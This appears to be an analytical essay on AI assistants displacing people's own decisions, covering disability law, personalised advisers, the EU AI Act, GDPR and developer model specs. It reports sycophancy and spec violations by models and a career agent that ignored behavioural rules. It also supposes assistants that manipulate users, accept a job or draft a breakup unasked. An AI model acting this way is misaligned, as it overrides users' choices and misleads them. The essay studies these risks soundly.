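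The Committee requires replacing substitutes with supported decision-making, in which people get help to form and express decisions that remain legally theirs. The support must be voluntary, respect the person's rights and preferences, and suit her needs. She must be able to get it without passing a test of mental capacity, however poor or severely impaired she is, and there must be safeguards against abuse.

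Kerr and Gruben, in *AIs as Substitute Decision-Makers* (2019), describe one form of support, a "circle" of relatives and friends who know how a person communicates and what she likes. Suppose a man with an intellectual disability wants to leave a group home for a flat of his own. His circle might visit the flat with him, explain the rent and discuss what he would do if he felt lonely. He may still choose the flat even if they think it unwise, a freedom that writers on disability call the "dignity of risk". A few small studies suggest that such support helps. In one from Australia, participants gained confidence and felt more in control of their lives.

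### Objections to the ban

Several governments don't accept the Committee's reading. According to the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Supported and substitute decision making*, Australia declared that the treaty allows others to decide for a person when necessary, as a last resort and with safeguards. The Australian Government's *Disability Royal Commission Progress Report 2025* repeats that position. In a statement reprinted in *Reservations and Declarations*, Canada goes further and reserves the right to keep substitute arrangements even if Article 12 requires it to eliminate them.

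The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities has not changed its view. It has repeated its concern about Canada's position, and it recently criticized Finland for doing too little to replace substitute decision-making with supported decision-making (compiled in International Disability Alliance, 2025).

Clinicians and lawyers have objected too. *Best interests, benefit, will and preference* quotes the psychiatrist George Szmukler, who calls the Committee's position absolutist and dramatically at odds with centuries of legal practice. The legal scholar John Dawson finds inconsistencies between different rights in the treaty. These could arise when a very ill person refuses treatment, since a right to decide for oneself can then conflict with a right to health.

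In practice, no amount of support will get an answer from Ruth's father, who is unconscious. When nobody can discover a person's wishes, the Committee asks for the best interpretation of their will and preferences. That rules out deciding by what a reasonable person would want, but someone still has to interpret the person's will and act on that interpretation, which looks very much like substituted judgement.

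Severe mental illness raises a different problem. A woman with bipolar disorder might write, while well, that doctors should treat her during her next episode even if she refuses. If she then refuses, her doctors must override either her earlier decision or her present one. *Psychiatric Advance Directives Under the Convention on the Rights of Persons With Disabilities* argues that the earlier instruction should be able to prevail, and notes that other UN human rights bodies disagree with the call for abolition.

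The critics seem right that abolition can't be complete, but their objections don't refute the Committee's main point. Most people under guardianship are not unconscious, and a law that removes all their decisions because they need help with some takes away far more than it has to.

The ban would cover only some cases of will substitution by AI. It would clearly cover a court that appointed a program to run a man's life against his wishes, but it would hardly cover the case of Ruth's unread letter, because nobody removed her legal capacity or imposed the assistant on her. A supporter with no legal power can still settle a decision, for instance by explaining only the options he likes. The Committee says that support should never amount to substitute decision-making, but to apply this to an AI assistant we would need to know when it had gone from helping with a decision to making it.

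Kerr and Gruben apply the same distinction to doctors. They argue that as patients move from substitute to supported decision-making, doctors may be moving the other way, because diagnostic AI increasingly makes decisions it once only supported. They borrow Stanley Milgram's idea of an "agentic shift", in which people stop seeing themselves as responsible and merely carry out an authority's decisions. Their everyday example is a driver who follows the navigation system even when the car is clearly heading the wrong way. Their claim about doctors is a hypothesis, and they didn't measure whether the shift is happening.

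A diagnosis differs from a patient's decision because others can check it, and nobody has a right to have a tumour diagnosed according to their values. But a doctor who treats an AI recommendation as settled is less likely to offer the patient alternatives, which limits what the patient can do. Kerr and Gruben therefore want developers to design medical AI as a support, so that the doctor can still discuss the choice with the patient.

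### Advisers built from a person's own data

Developers can build similar models of people who are able to decide for themselves. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) discusses personalised advisers, which aim to help users live better by their own standards. Such an adviser would learn a user's values from interviews and perhaps from her online activity, and could revise its model of her as she changed, whereas a generic adviser might apply utilitarianism or Calvinism to everybody.

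Lang's adviser would contain a digital duplicate, which models the user as she is now, and a second model of her aspirational self, the person she hopes to become. The adviser would recommend whatever it predicts will bring her closer to that aspirational self.

Imagine a user who gave up meat two years ago, has since lapsed, and has told the adviser that she wants to be a vegetarian again. A host offers her lamb. The adviser reminds her of her goal, and she answers that vegetarianism doesn't matter to her. Lang sees three possible explanations:

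- The adviser misunderstood her from the start.
- Her values have changed.
- She still holds the value but is making excuses, or doesn't know her own mind.

In the first two cases the adviser should correct its models, while in the third it should remind her of what she wanted. Lang calls the difficulty of choosing between these responses the Anchoring Problem. An adviser that "drops anchor" keeps to her earlier values and may hold her to a goal she has outgrown. One that "chases the horizon" accepts whatever she says today and may help her excuse every lapse.

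An adviser may not be able to tell from her words which case it is. If she says "This is too demanding," she could be making a weak excuse or sincerely discovering what she can live with. Guilt isn't conclusive either. Lang mentions Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim, an escaped slave, even though he believes it is wrong and feels guilty about it. An adviser that followed Huck's stated values would have told him to turn Jim in.

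Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user question each other. The adviser can point out that the user's words don't match what she said in January and ask what has changed. The more sudden and unexplained the change, the more explanation it may demand before it updates its models, but it doesn't veto her choice.

This largely answers the question of which self an adviser should serve, since the adviser can describe both to her and let her say which one she stands by. But that works only if the system just gives advice. If it also orders her food, and it judges her explanation inadequate and keeps its old model, it will order the vegetarian dish after she has said she wants lamb. She doesn't have to justify her change of mind to her assistant, so it should follow what she says now unless she authorised it beforehand to hold her to the goal.

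The philosopher Matthieu Queloz doubts that a user and an AI adviser would reason as equals. He imagines the adviser telling a user that she felt differently on 132 earlier occasions and that her present denial is an outlier. Few people could match such a memory. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2025), Lang agrees that this would be hard to resist but thinks it should be hard to resist, because we would take it seriously if thirty close friends and relatives said the same, or if we found the pattern in our own diaries.

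That is a good reply if the dispute is about what the user has valued up to now. But she may be deciding to value something else from now on, in which case the 132 occasions show only how large a change she is making. When a man who has drunk every evening for years says he doesn't drink any more, he is saying something important, even though every entry in his diary is evidence against it.

### Is predicting a choice the same as making it?

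Someone might apply the test of fit with Ruth's values again and argue that a good enough model could decide for her without replacing her will, because it works out what follows from those values.

But correctly predicting an act isn't the same as performing it, as with the apology that Ruth never saw. Lang describes an experiment in which researchers trained a language model on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and readers could not reliably tell its answers from his. Yet if the model wrote that a theory was false, Dennett would not have asserted this, even if it was what he would have said. He couldn't fairly be accused of contradicting himself if he later said the opposite. Queloz makes a similar point about choices, objecting that a personalised model "seeks to predict what the agent must decide".

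Accurately predicting a person's choices also doesn't give anyone the authority to make them. A stranger who perfectly predicted Ruth's weekly shopping and charged it to her card would have spent her money without permission.

Now suppose she lets an assistant act on its predictions, and over a year it makes 200 decisions for her with 90% accuracy. In 180 of them it does what she would have done, and in 20 it does something else. Whether that is acceptable depends on which decisions those 20 are. A model learns most easily what a person does often, so the errors may be concentrated in rare and important decisions, as in this invented example.

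| Kind of decision | Number | Matches | Mismatches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine (groceries, appointments) | 180 | 171 | 9 | 95% |
| Important (work, family, health) | 20 | 9 | 11 | 45% |
| All | 200 | 180 | 20 | 90% |

The overall figure is true, but the assistant gets most of the important decisions wrong. Ruth can't find the 20 mismatches by looking at the results, because each of them may seem reasonable. She would have to make the decisions herself and compare them with the assistant's, so the assistant would save her no work.

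A defender could point out that people aren't consistent either. If Ruth made the same 200 decisions again a fortnight later, she might decide 20 of them differently. But she may have learned something or changed her mind, and others can ask her about her new answers and hold her to them. No change of mind explains why the assistant's answers differ from hers.

The difficulty is greatest when a person's values have changed since the assistant was trained. Suppose the assistant learned from two years of messages in which a woman put her career first. Then her father has a stroke and comes home barely able to speak, and she finds that she wants to spend her afternoons with him. When her firm offers her a promotion that involves constant travel, the assistant has excellent evidence that she would want it and accepts on her behalf.

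The assistant might have noticed the stroke and adjusted its forecast. But many changes in a person's values have no such visible cause, and an assistant that acts without asking loses its best chance of detecting them. If it had asked Ruth about the promotion, she would have refused, and it would have learned that its model was out of date. Because it accepted for her, its records now wrongly show that Ruth put her career first again.

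Ruth's father's doctors had to rely on a guess because he couldn't answer. Ruth can answer, so a prediction about her is most useful for deciding which questions to ask her. If the assistant is 99% confident that she wants her usual coffee, it can order it under her standing permission. But it should ask her about a promotion, however confident it is, because answering takes her a minute and she may give an answer she has never given before.

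## What do existing laws and developers' rules forbid?

Hardly any law protects Ruth from an assistant that in effect makes her decisions. Most rules that sound relevant protect people from decisions that banks, employers or public bodies make about them. The main European rule on AI manipulation covers a person's own choices, but only when significant harm is likely.

We can test each rule against two versions of Ruth's job offer. In (d), the assistant tells her to take the job, and she sends the attached resignation letter without reading it. In (e), the assistant accepts the job under a standing instruction she gave months earlier. Ruth presumably lives in Britain, since she counts in pounds, but we can ask how each rule would apply to her if she lived where it is in force.

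### Manipulation that does harm

The European Union's AI Act bans some practices outright. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to Radel-Cormann (2025), in *Prohibited AI practices*. The most relevant one is Article 5(1)(a), on manipulation. The European Commission has published non-binding guidelines that split it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
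2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour. They must appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision, so that she takes one she would not otherwise have taken.
4. The result causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are heavy, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly. When Ruth uses an assistant privately, the Act places duties on the company that provides it, not on her.

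The Commission's high standard for an informed decision requires a person to understand her options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect her own behaviour. Ruth falls well short of this in (d), since she hasn't read the letter. But the ban concerns damage to her ability to decide, and she had that ability and didn't use it. An assistant that openly tells her "take it" also uses no manipulative technique, and if the job suits her, nobody is harmed. Version (d) therefore doesn't meet the last three conditions, and neither does (e).

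A small change could bring (d) under the ban. Suppose the developer trained the assistant to fill vacancies, and it learned not to mention that the new firm is laying people off. The ban could apply even if nobody at the company intended this, because the guidelines cover systems that pick up manipulative techniques from their training data or from getting better feedback when they use them. If Ruth then lost both jobs, the financial harm might well be significant, especially since long-lasting harm usually counts as significant. The company could still argue that the manipulation was incidental and that it had taken proper precautions.

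The fourth condition matters most for will substitution. The Commission says that the ban exists to protect autonomy as well as well-being, but the main harms it lists are physical, psychological, financial and economic, and do not include losing a decision to somebody else. In one of its examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The Commission says that Article 5(1)(a) does not forbid this, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. Other laws may still apply. Fahmy, by contrast, thought that a friend who secretly destroys a smoker's cigarettes wrongs him even if he ends up healthier.

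Gradual substitution is also hard to fit under these rules. The guidelines recognise that psychological harm can build up slowly, and give the example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. But if years of good advice left Ruth unable to choose a flat by herself, she would have lost a skill without becoming ill, and the assistant might never have manipulated her.

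An earlier draft of the ban mentioned only subliminal techniques and only physical or psychological harm. In *What Is a Subliminal Technique?*, Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues (2023) argued that this draft would miss most of the troubling cases if "subliminal" meant stimuli that people don't notice. Such stimuli have weak effects and seem to trigger only actions that a person already intends. Uber, however, has kept drivers at work with visible messages telling them how few dollars they were from an arbitrary target. The final text added manipulative and deceptive techniques, which answers much of this criticism. But none of the paper's examples involves someone being given a verdict they asked for.

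### Oversight of high-risk systems

Article 14 of the same Act comes closer to addressing what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select staff or lenders use to score applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

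The design must also enable them to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article mentions this danger particularly for systems that give recommendations for decisions people will make.

That describes Ruth's situation in (d) quite well, but the article probably doesn't cover it. A general assistant that discusses a job with the candidate is not an employer's selection tool, and the overseers in the article work for the organisation using the system. Even if the article did apply, the assistant could easily comply. Ruth can already disregard its advice, and a warning under each reply not to rely on it too much might be enough to make her aware of the bias.

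Awareness may not change much anyway. A clerk with two minutes for each file will follow the software even if someone has warned her about automation bias. In the puzzle experiments, people rejected more wrong answers when they earned money for right ones and learned their results. Those measures changed people's situation, not just what they knew about themselves. *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes the related argument that the law's focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias.

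The duties on high-risk systems also do not start until December 2027 for uses such as employment. The European Parliament and the Council agreed on this new timeline in May 2026, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human review it.

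The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice that lawyers call SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. The agency calculated how likely people were to repay a loan and passed the score to banks. It could argue that it decided nothing, because the bank had the final word. A German court therefore asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was already an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. GRC World Forums' *This EU Court Case Could Expand the GDPR’s ‘Automated Decision-Making’ Rules* reprints the question.

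The Court held that producing the credit score was itself a decision. It reasoned that if only the bank's act counted, companies could get round Article 22 by dividing the work between them, leaving a gap in people's legal protection. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's observation that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* says that the Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they don't know about it.

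In effect, the Court rejected the final-word test. It considered how regularly the outcome followed the score, which is similar to asking what would have happened with a different score. A court can answer that question for a bank because the bank has decided thousands of cases. Ruth resigns only once, so there is no pattern to show whether the assistant's verdict determined her choice, though a long record of her other decisions might help.

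The reasoning in SCHUFA fits (d), because Ruth draws on the assistant's verdict at least as strongly as the bank drew on the score. But the rule doesn't fit, because the judgment concerns a third party that uses a score about someone else, and Ruth is both the person assessed and the person who acts.

Version (e) fits the words of Article 22 better. Software commits Ruth to an employment contract, which has legal effects for her, and no human is involved at the time. Even so, her standing instruction would probably count as explicit consent if it was clear enough. The remedy of human review also shows that the legislators had other cases in mind. If Ruth asked the company behind the assistant for a review, one of its employees would consider whether she should live near her father. She would be better off with a day to cancel the acceptance herself.

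In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the amended article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise between the member states then left the change out, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. Negotiations on the GDPR continued, and the Council of the EU discussed a second compromise text on 24 April 2026.

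Britain has already replaced its version of Article 22 with a rule more permissive than the EU's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most solely automated decisions as long as the organisation provides safeguards like human review. It counts a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, which covers cases where an official approves whatever the software proposes. If Ruth were a manager and sent an employee's dismissal letter unread, her involvement would hardly be meaningful. But the Act doesn't apply when she sends her own resignation unread, because it regulates what organisations decide about the people whose data they hold.

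### Companions and employers

China's rules on human-like AI interaction services, in force since 15 July 2026, are unusual because they address what a service does to its own users. The country's internet regulator published a draft in December 2025 covering services that imitate a human personality and engage people emotionally. The draft banned providers from using algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions.

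That wording would apply to a companion that told Ruth she would be abandoning it if she stayed with her father. It would not obviously apply to (d), where the assistant needs no personality and sets no trap, or to (e), where it follows her instructions. A ban on inducing "unreasonable" decisions also requires somebody to judge which decisions are reasonable, and does not protect someone whom an assistant has trapped into a sensible one.

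California's September 2026 ban on firing people by AI alone also concerns decisions made about people. It would protect Ruth if her employer let software dismiss her, but not if her own software resigned for her, even though she would lose the same job.

### Whom the rules protect

| Rule | What triggers it | Whom it mainly protects | Catches (d)? | Catches (e)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | manipulation or deception likely to cause significant harm | anyone the system influences | no | no |
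| EU AI Act, Article 14 | use of a high-risk system | people whom its use affects | no | no |
| GDPR, Article 22 | a solely automated decision with legal or similar effects | the person decided about | no | perhaps, but her consent probably permits it |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | a significant decision without meaningful human involvement | the person decided about | no | perhaps, but it is allowed with safeguards |
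| China's rules (December 2025 draft) | emotional or other manipulation by a human-like service | the service's users | no | no |
| California's ban | firing by AI alone | the employee | no | no |

Four of the six rules mostly cover institutions' decisions, partly because these are easier to regulate. A loan applicant doesn't choose the bank's software and can't ignore its decision, and an inspector can compare the bank's files with its results. The UN disability convention protects a person's own power to decide, but mainly against a substitute decision-maker with legal authority over her, which an AI assistant doesn't have.

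Lawmakers also have a good reason to hold back. Ruth asked for the advice, and a law against sending letters unread would force her to deliberate for her own good, which Sunstein objects to. But respect for consent can't fully explain what the law allows. The chatbot in the Commission's example isn't banned because it benefits the smokers, even though they may not have agreed to subliminal steering.

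### The right to a human decision

A person may also have a claim to a human decision-maker, even when a machine would decide correctly. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, defends such a right for some high-stakes decisions by people like judges and doctors. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Judges and doctors have duties to particular people because of their roles.
2. When they take a decision that could change someone's life, they owe her "recognition respect", Stephen Darwall's term for the respect due to people simply as moral agents.
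3. To show it, someone has to appreciate what the decision means for this person and take responsibility for it. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight.
4. An AI system can't do so, because it lacks self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability.
5. So a defendant whom an AI system sentences loses something, even if every judge would have passed the same sentence.

It would not be enough for a judge to read out the system's result. Susienka also doubts that letting the judge override it would help much, because people under pressure to conform seldom use such powers. She quotes Karen Yeung's warning in a report that such people may become "moral crumple zones", there mainly to take the blame for a system they only partly control.

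Susienka is persuasive about what is missing. A man about to go to prison for life may reasonably want to face somebody who understands what that means. But she doesn't show how much the loss matters compared with other things. An innocent defendant would presumably give up the judge's attention for a machine that acquits him. A judge with forty cases that day may not bear much moral weight either. Susienka also goes too far when she writes that probability tells us nothing about an individual case, because a patient who learns that nine in ten people like him recover has learned something about his prospects. She leaves public debate to settle which decisions the right should cover, and she presents it as a moral right without asking whether current law contains it.

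This right would not help Ruth much, because she claims that she should decide for herself, while the defendant claims that some responsible person should decide about him. If a human careers adviser had told her to take the job and she had sent his draft of her resignation letter unread, a human would have made the decision and been responsible for it, but that human would not have been Ruth.

Susienka also argues that outsourcing damages the dignity of those who do it, and this part of the argument does apply to Ruth. If AI systems work out our preferences from our data and act for us, we may stop seeing ourselves as responsible for what happens. This might happen to Ruth after several years of standing instructions like the one in (e). But Susienka is thinking mainly of citizens and their societies and, like Mill, gives a reason to expect this effect without measuring it.

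### When nobody formally takes over

In care settings, a person can keep every legal right to decide and still find those rights difficult to use. *Between the Algorithm’s Recommendation and the Individual’s Will* (Łaszewska-Hellrigel, 2026), a Polish legal study, examines two cases constructed from patterns in medicine and elder care. They show how AI advice could displace a person's own choice, but not how often it does.

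In the first case, a man with severe respiratory failure is alert and able to decide. He accepts oxygen and relief for his symptoms but calmly refuses a ventilator, knowing it would probably prolong his life. The hospital's AI system gives him a very high risk score and repeatedly warns the staff not to delay treatment.

The law clearly allows a competent adult to refuse life-sustaining treatment, even if others think the decision is tragic. Łaszewska-Hellrigel cites the English case *Re B*, in which the court recognised this. The hospital's AI system has no authority over the patient, and the doctor still signs the orders. But where a doctor once needed a reason to override the patient, she now has to explain why she departed from the system's alert if she respects his refusal. If the hospital's records describe him as "non-compliant" and its reviews reward staff who follow the alerts, she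 will be tempted to ask him again.

A power to override the system, like the one in Article 14, would protect the patient indirectly, but only if the doctor could use it without risking her career.

In the second case, an older woman with early cognitive impairment wants to stay in her home. After two incidents of confusion, her daughter arranges a door sensor, medication reminders and an alarm that goes off if she stops moving for too long. The woman agrees, partly to reassure her family. Over the following months, the provider adds software that classifies her behaviour as normal or abnormal, then night-time wandering alerts, and then spoken prompts. The daughter then asks for a hallway camera. When the woman says that she feels watched, they tell her that her risk has gone up.

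Łaszewska-Hellrigel argues that consent to the first sensors doesn't extend to the camera, because the woman would be agreeing to something different. Data protection principles, such as using data only for the purpose it was collected for, support the same conclusion. Because each step is easy to defend on its own, nobody notices a moment when she loses control of her home. This resembles the gradual substitution that Xu and colleagues describe, except that she objects and the others carry on.

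With the camera, the daughter and the provider are largely the ones displacing the woman's will, and the AI system is just their tool. The risk score has a larger role because the provider used it to answer the woman's objection, and she would find a score harder to argue with than her daughter's worry.

Łaszewska-Hellrigel wants institutions to explain what a system does, record the person's own reasons, ask for consent again whenever monitoring becomes more intrusive, protect staff who don't follow an alert, and give people a way to object. These safeguards suit hospitals and care providers, which have records, staff and procedures. Ruth's conversation with her assistant has a record but no staff or procedures.

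### What developers tell their models to do

The rules closest to Ruth's case are those AI companies write for their own models. In January 2026, Anthropic published the current version of its "constitution", which describes the character and conduct it wants from its Claude models. Under the constitution, Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and care about their long-term well-being as well as what they want now. It should be wary of promoting its own views and should encourage independent thinking. By default, it should keep its opinions on divisive political questions to itself, but it should give honest assessments and not be deliberately vague.

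The constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for computer code, for instance, may not want to learn how to write it. This is the endorsement test again, and it has the same weakness, because long reliance can itself lead a person to approve of it. A model that sees only one conversation also has to guess what the person would endorse.

OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda and warns against flattering them. In October 2025 the company added a section on respecting users' ties to other people, meant to discourage isolation and emotional reliance on the assistant. If a user asked whether to move for a job, the rule on agendas would forbid the assistant to secretly favour moving in order to fill vacancies, but it would not forbid a frank "take it" if the user had asked for a verdict.

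Neither document forbids (d) or (e), and under both, the assistant would normally help with a letter that Ruth had asked for. The documents do address people who want advice about their own lives, which the laws mostly don't. But Ruth can't enforce them, and each company can change its document at any time.

### Whether models follow the rules

Models don't always behave as their developers' documents describe. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to the company's specification. OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted different kinds of feedback.

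In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) carried out what they call the first systematic audit of this problem. They took 118 statements from three documents: a 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's 2023 constitution, and Google's rules for a model called Sparrow. An AI model generated situations to test each statement, and the researchers kept twenty prompts per statement, or 2,360 in all. They collected replies from 16 models from six developers, and other models judged whether each reply complied with the statement being tested.

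The main measure sets a low bar, since it tests only whether a company's models follow the company's own rules, as judged by the company's own model. Anthropic's models complied in 81.6% of cases, OpenAI's in 75.9% and Google's in 64%. The figures were similar when models from all three companies acted as judges. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did worse on some important rules, including those on political manipulation and regulated advice.

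The researchers chose prompts that would produce both good and bad replies, so Claude probably broke the rules less often in everyday use than in the audit, where about one in five replies did. The models and the Anthropic document are also out of date, and the audit reports no separate result on whether models leave personal decisions to the user. The conversations in *Who's in Charge?* are more relevant to that question. Some of them contained ready-to-send messages and verdicts on people's partners, which fit poorly with the aim of encouraging independent thinking. But the conversations took place a month before Anthropic published its present constitution, so they can't show how well Claude follows it.

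In the audit, most models scored badly on a rule about advice in OpenAI's specification. The assistant was supposed to help prevent imminent harm without being "prescriptive about the solution". It had to admit its lack of expertise and offer only generic advice. Ahmed and colleagues looked into the low scores and found that the judges had marked replies as violations for explaining how to perform CPR. These replies broke the rule's wording but served its purpose, since a person whose friend has stopped breathing needs to be told what to do.

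## Could a general rule against will substitution be made to work?

Suppose a legislator wanted to forbid will substitution directly, which no existing law does. A plain rule might read:

> An AI system shall not settle a significant personal decision that the user has not knowingly delegated.

This wording leaves people free to hand over decisions, so it avoids the objection that a ban would force them to choose. It also seems to cover Ruth's unread letter of resignation, since she never told the assistant to decide about her job. But it causes problems with ordinary requests.

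### A restaurant and a breakup message

Ruth asks her assistant where to eat dinner, it names a Thai restaurant, and she goes. The assistant has settled her decision, but the rule doesn't apply because the decision isn't significant.

If the rule covers only significant choices, someone has to decide which choices are significant. A legislator could list home, work, health, relationships and large sums of money, but that list would leave out an assistant's choice of a wine bar, which matters a great deal to a man who stopped drinking a month ago. The man knows better what matters to him, but he may not notice in time. If the system decides, it has to judge what is important in his life, which is the kind of judgement the rule was supposed to leave to him.

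*Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?* (Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem for personal assistants in general. Nobody can list an assistant's duties until someone defines the domain it works in, and nobody has yet done that for an assistant that may handle anything from plane tickets to contracts. The best available answer is probably a list plus anything the user has told the system is important. The man could then protect himself by mentioning once that he doesn't drink.

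Suppose another man complains that his girlfriend has cancelled dinner again, and asks how to reply. The assistant writes a message ending the relationship, and he presses "send". Anyone's list of decisions the rule should cover would include relationships, but the developer could cite his click as evidence that the choice was his. The rule shouldn't count the click as knowing delegation, since a person can approve something without deciding it. But it is hard to say what should count instead, because people would press a second button saying "I have made this decision myself" as quickly as the first.

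The assistant's contribution is easier to check. The man asked for a reply, and the assistant drafted one containing a decision he hadn't raised. If he had written "I've decided to leave her, help me say it kindly", the same draft would have been help. So the rule could forbid a system from turning a request for help into a decision the user hasn't raised, and anyone who read the conversation could tell whether it had done so.

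### A cancer treatment

A man with early prostate cancer has learned that surgery and radiotherapy offer him similar chances of survival but different side effects. He asks his AI assistant which he should have. Has he knowingly delegated the decision by asking?

How much a general rule against will substitution forbids depends on whether a person who asks an assistant for a verdict and follows it has made his own choice. If he has, the rule forbids very little, because users nearly always asked for a verdict in the Claude conversations with the potential to distort value judgements. If he hasn't, the assistant may have to refuse him an answer that his brother would give.

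Refusing to recommend an option can do harm. Suppose another patient has a cancer that chemotherapy usually cures, and he wants to try a herbal remedy first. An assistant that listed points on both sides and told him the choice was his would leave him worse informed than a blunt friend would. He might take the balanced list as a sign that doctors disagree.

The rule therefore has to let a system recommend an option to someone who asks, as long as it states what the recommendation depends on. The system might tell the man with prostate cancer that surgery suits him better if bowel problems would bother him more than incontinence. It should tell the other man that the remedy won't cure him. But stating the reasons is a weak protection. In the bridge experiment by Krügel and colleagues, advice swayed people just as strongly when it came without an argument, so some readers may follow a recommendation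 without considering whether its condition applies to them.

### A vote

A voter asks an AI system whom to vote for, reads one name and votes for it. She knowingly handed over the decision, so the rule permits this.

But her vote also affects other people. Suppose two million voters ask the same assistant how to vote, and the 200,000 who follow its advice would otherwise have split evenly between two parties. If the assistant names the same party to all of them, the gap between the parties changes by 200,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. The result would affect the whole country, but only the voters who asked have consented to this.

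So the rule needs an exception that forbids recommending how to vote, even on request. This disadvantages a voter with two jobs and no time to read manifestos. The assistant should still tell her which party would raise the state pension if she asks. But if she listed her ten priorities and asked which party matched most of them, the answer would be very close to a recommendation.

### A user in crisis

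A woman writes that her partner has hit her and is now asleep, and she begs her AI assistant to tell her what to do. The assistant should tell her to call the emergency services and get somewhere safe. A strict reading of the rule would absurdly stop it from settling whether she leaves the house, because she is too frightened to delegate anything knowingly. OpenAI's rule against "prescriptive" advice failed in the same way when judges applied it to instructions for CPR.

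An exception for immediate danger would solve this, provided it covers only what she has to do to be safe tonight. It shouldn't let the assistant decide whether she ends the relationship.

The right response is less clear when someone begs for an answer but isn't in danger. A student who hasn't slept for three nights writes that he can't bear another day of not knowing whether to leave medical school. An answer would relieve him, but he is so exhausted that he might accept any answer. The assistant could tell him to sleep and decide next week, which would also be making a choice for him, but a much smaller one.

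### Hundreds of small choices

After taking the job, Ruth tells an AI agent to arrange her move for under £3,000. It makes 400 choices, including which districts to search, which flats to rule out because they have no lift, and which van to hire. She delegated the task, and hardly any of the choices matters on its own. But she ends up with a two-year lease in a district that has no direct train to her father.

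Asking her to approve every choice wouldn't help. At thirty seconds each, 400 approvals would take three hours and twenty minutes, and she would soon be clicking without reading. Kuilman and colleagues note that an agent may make too many choices to explain each one. They also cite Di Nucci's control paradox, in which people give up direct control of something to get it done more easily and then risk losing control altogether.

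Their own approach starts from "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. For a personal assistant, it would mean roughly that the user knows what the agent is allowed to do, can understand and question its actions, knows their consequences, and can intervene. These requirements can conflict with doing the job well. An agent that acts on what Ruth would want if she had more time and knowledge might get her a better flat, but she would find its choices harder to follow and correct. An agent that follows her present wishes is easier to check but may keep her in poor routines.

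A practical repair is to make the agent stop at steps that exceed a limit Ruth set or that she can't easily undo. She would then hear about the lease but not the van. She might still miss the choice of district, because searching in one area costs nothing and looks easy to reverse until she has signed for a flat there.

### What is left of the rule

With these repairs, the rule might read:

> An AI system must not act on a significant personal decision outside limits the user has knowingly set, and must ask before any step that is hard to undo. It must not turn a request for help into a decision the user has not raised. It may recommend an option to a user who asks, if it states the facts and values the recommendation depends on, but it must not recommend how to vote. It may tell a person in immediate danger how to get to safety.

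The repaired rule handles the six cases better, but it no longer forbids will substitution. Suppose Ruth asks whether to take the job. The assistant recommends it, states what the recommendation depends on, and drafts a resignation letter when she asks for one. The assistant has fully complied with the rule, but if Ruth skims its reply and sends the letter unread, its judgement has still settled her decision. The rule can't prevent this because it governs only what the system does, and will substitution also depends on what the user does with the reply.

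The original wording covered both, but a system might not follow a rule like that. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) reports on a conversational agent that helped young adults reflect on their careers. The researchers examined all 17,930 turns of conversation, held under two sets of instructions. The agent followed only rules that somebody could check, and none of the rules about how to behave. This is only one agent, and others may do better. But the result suggests that a vague duty to respect the user's will could have little effect, while a rule precise enough to follow would leave out much of what matters.

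### Catching violations

A regulator might keep the original rule and look for violations with a monitor, a program that reads conversations and flags suspected cases. Suppose that 1 conversation in 2,000 is a true case, and that the monitor catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of all other conversations. A million conversations would then give:

| | Conversations | Flagged | Not flagged |
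|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| Other conversations | 999,500 | 9,995 | 989,505 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 10,445 | 989,555 |

Only 450 of the 10,445 flags, or about 4%, are right. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever true cases are rare. Even if the monitor caught all 500 true cases, only about 5% of its flags would be right. If it still caught 450, it could wrongly flag only about one innocent conversation in 2,200 for half its flags to be right.

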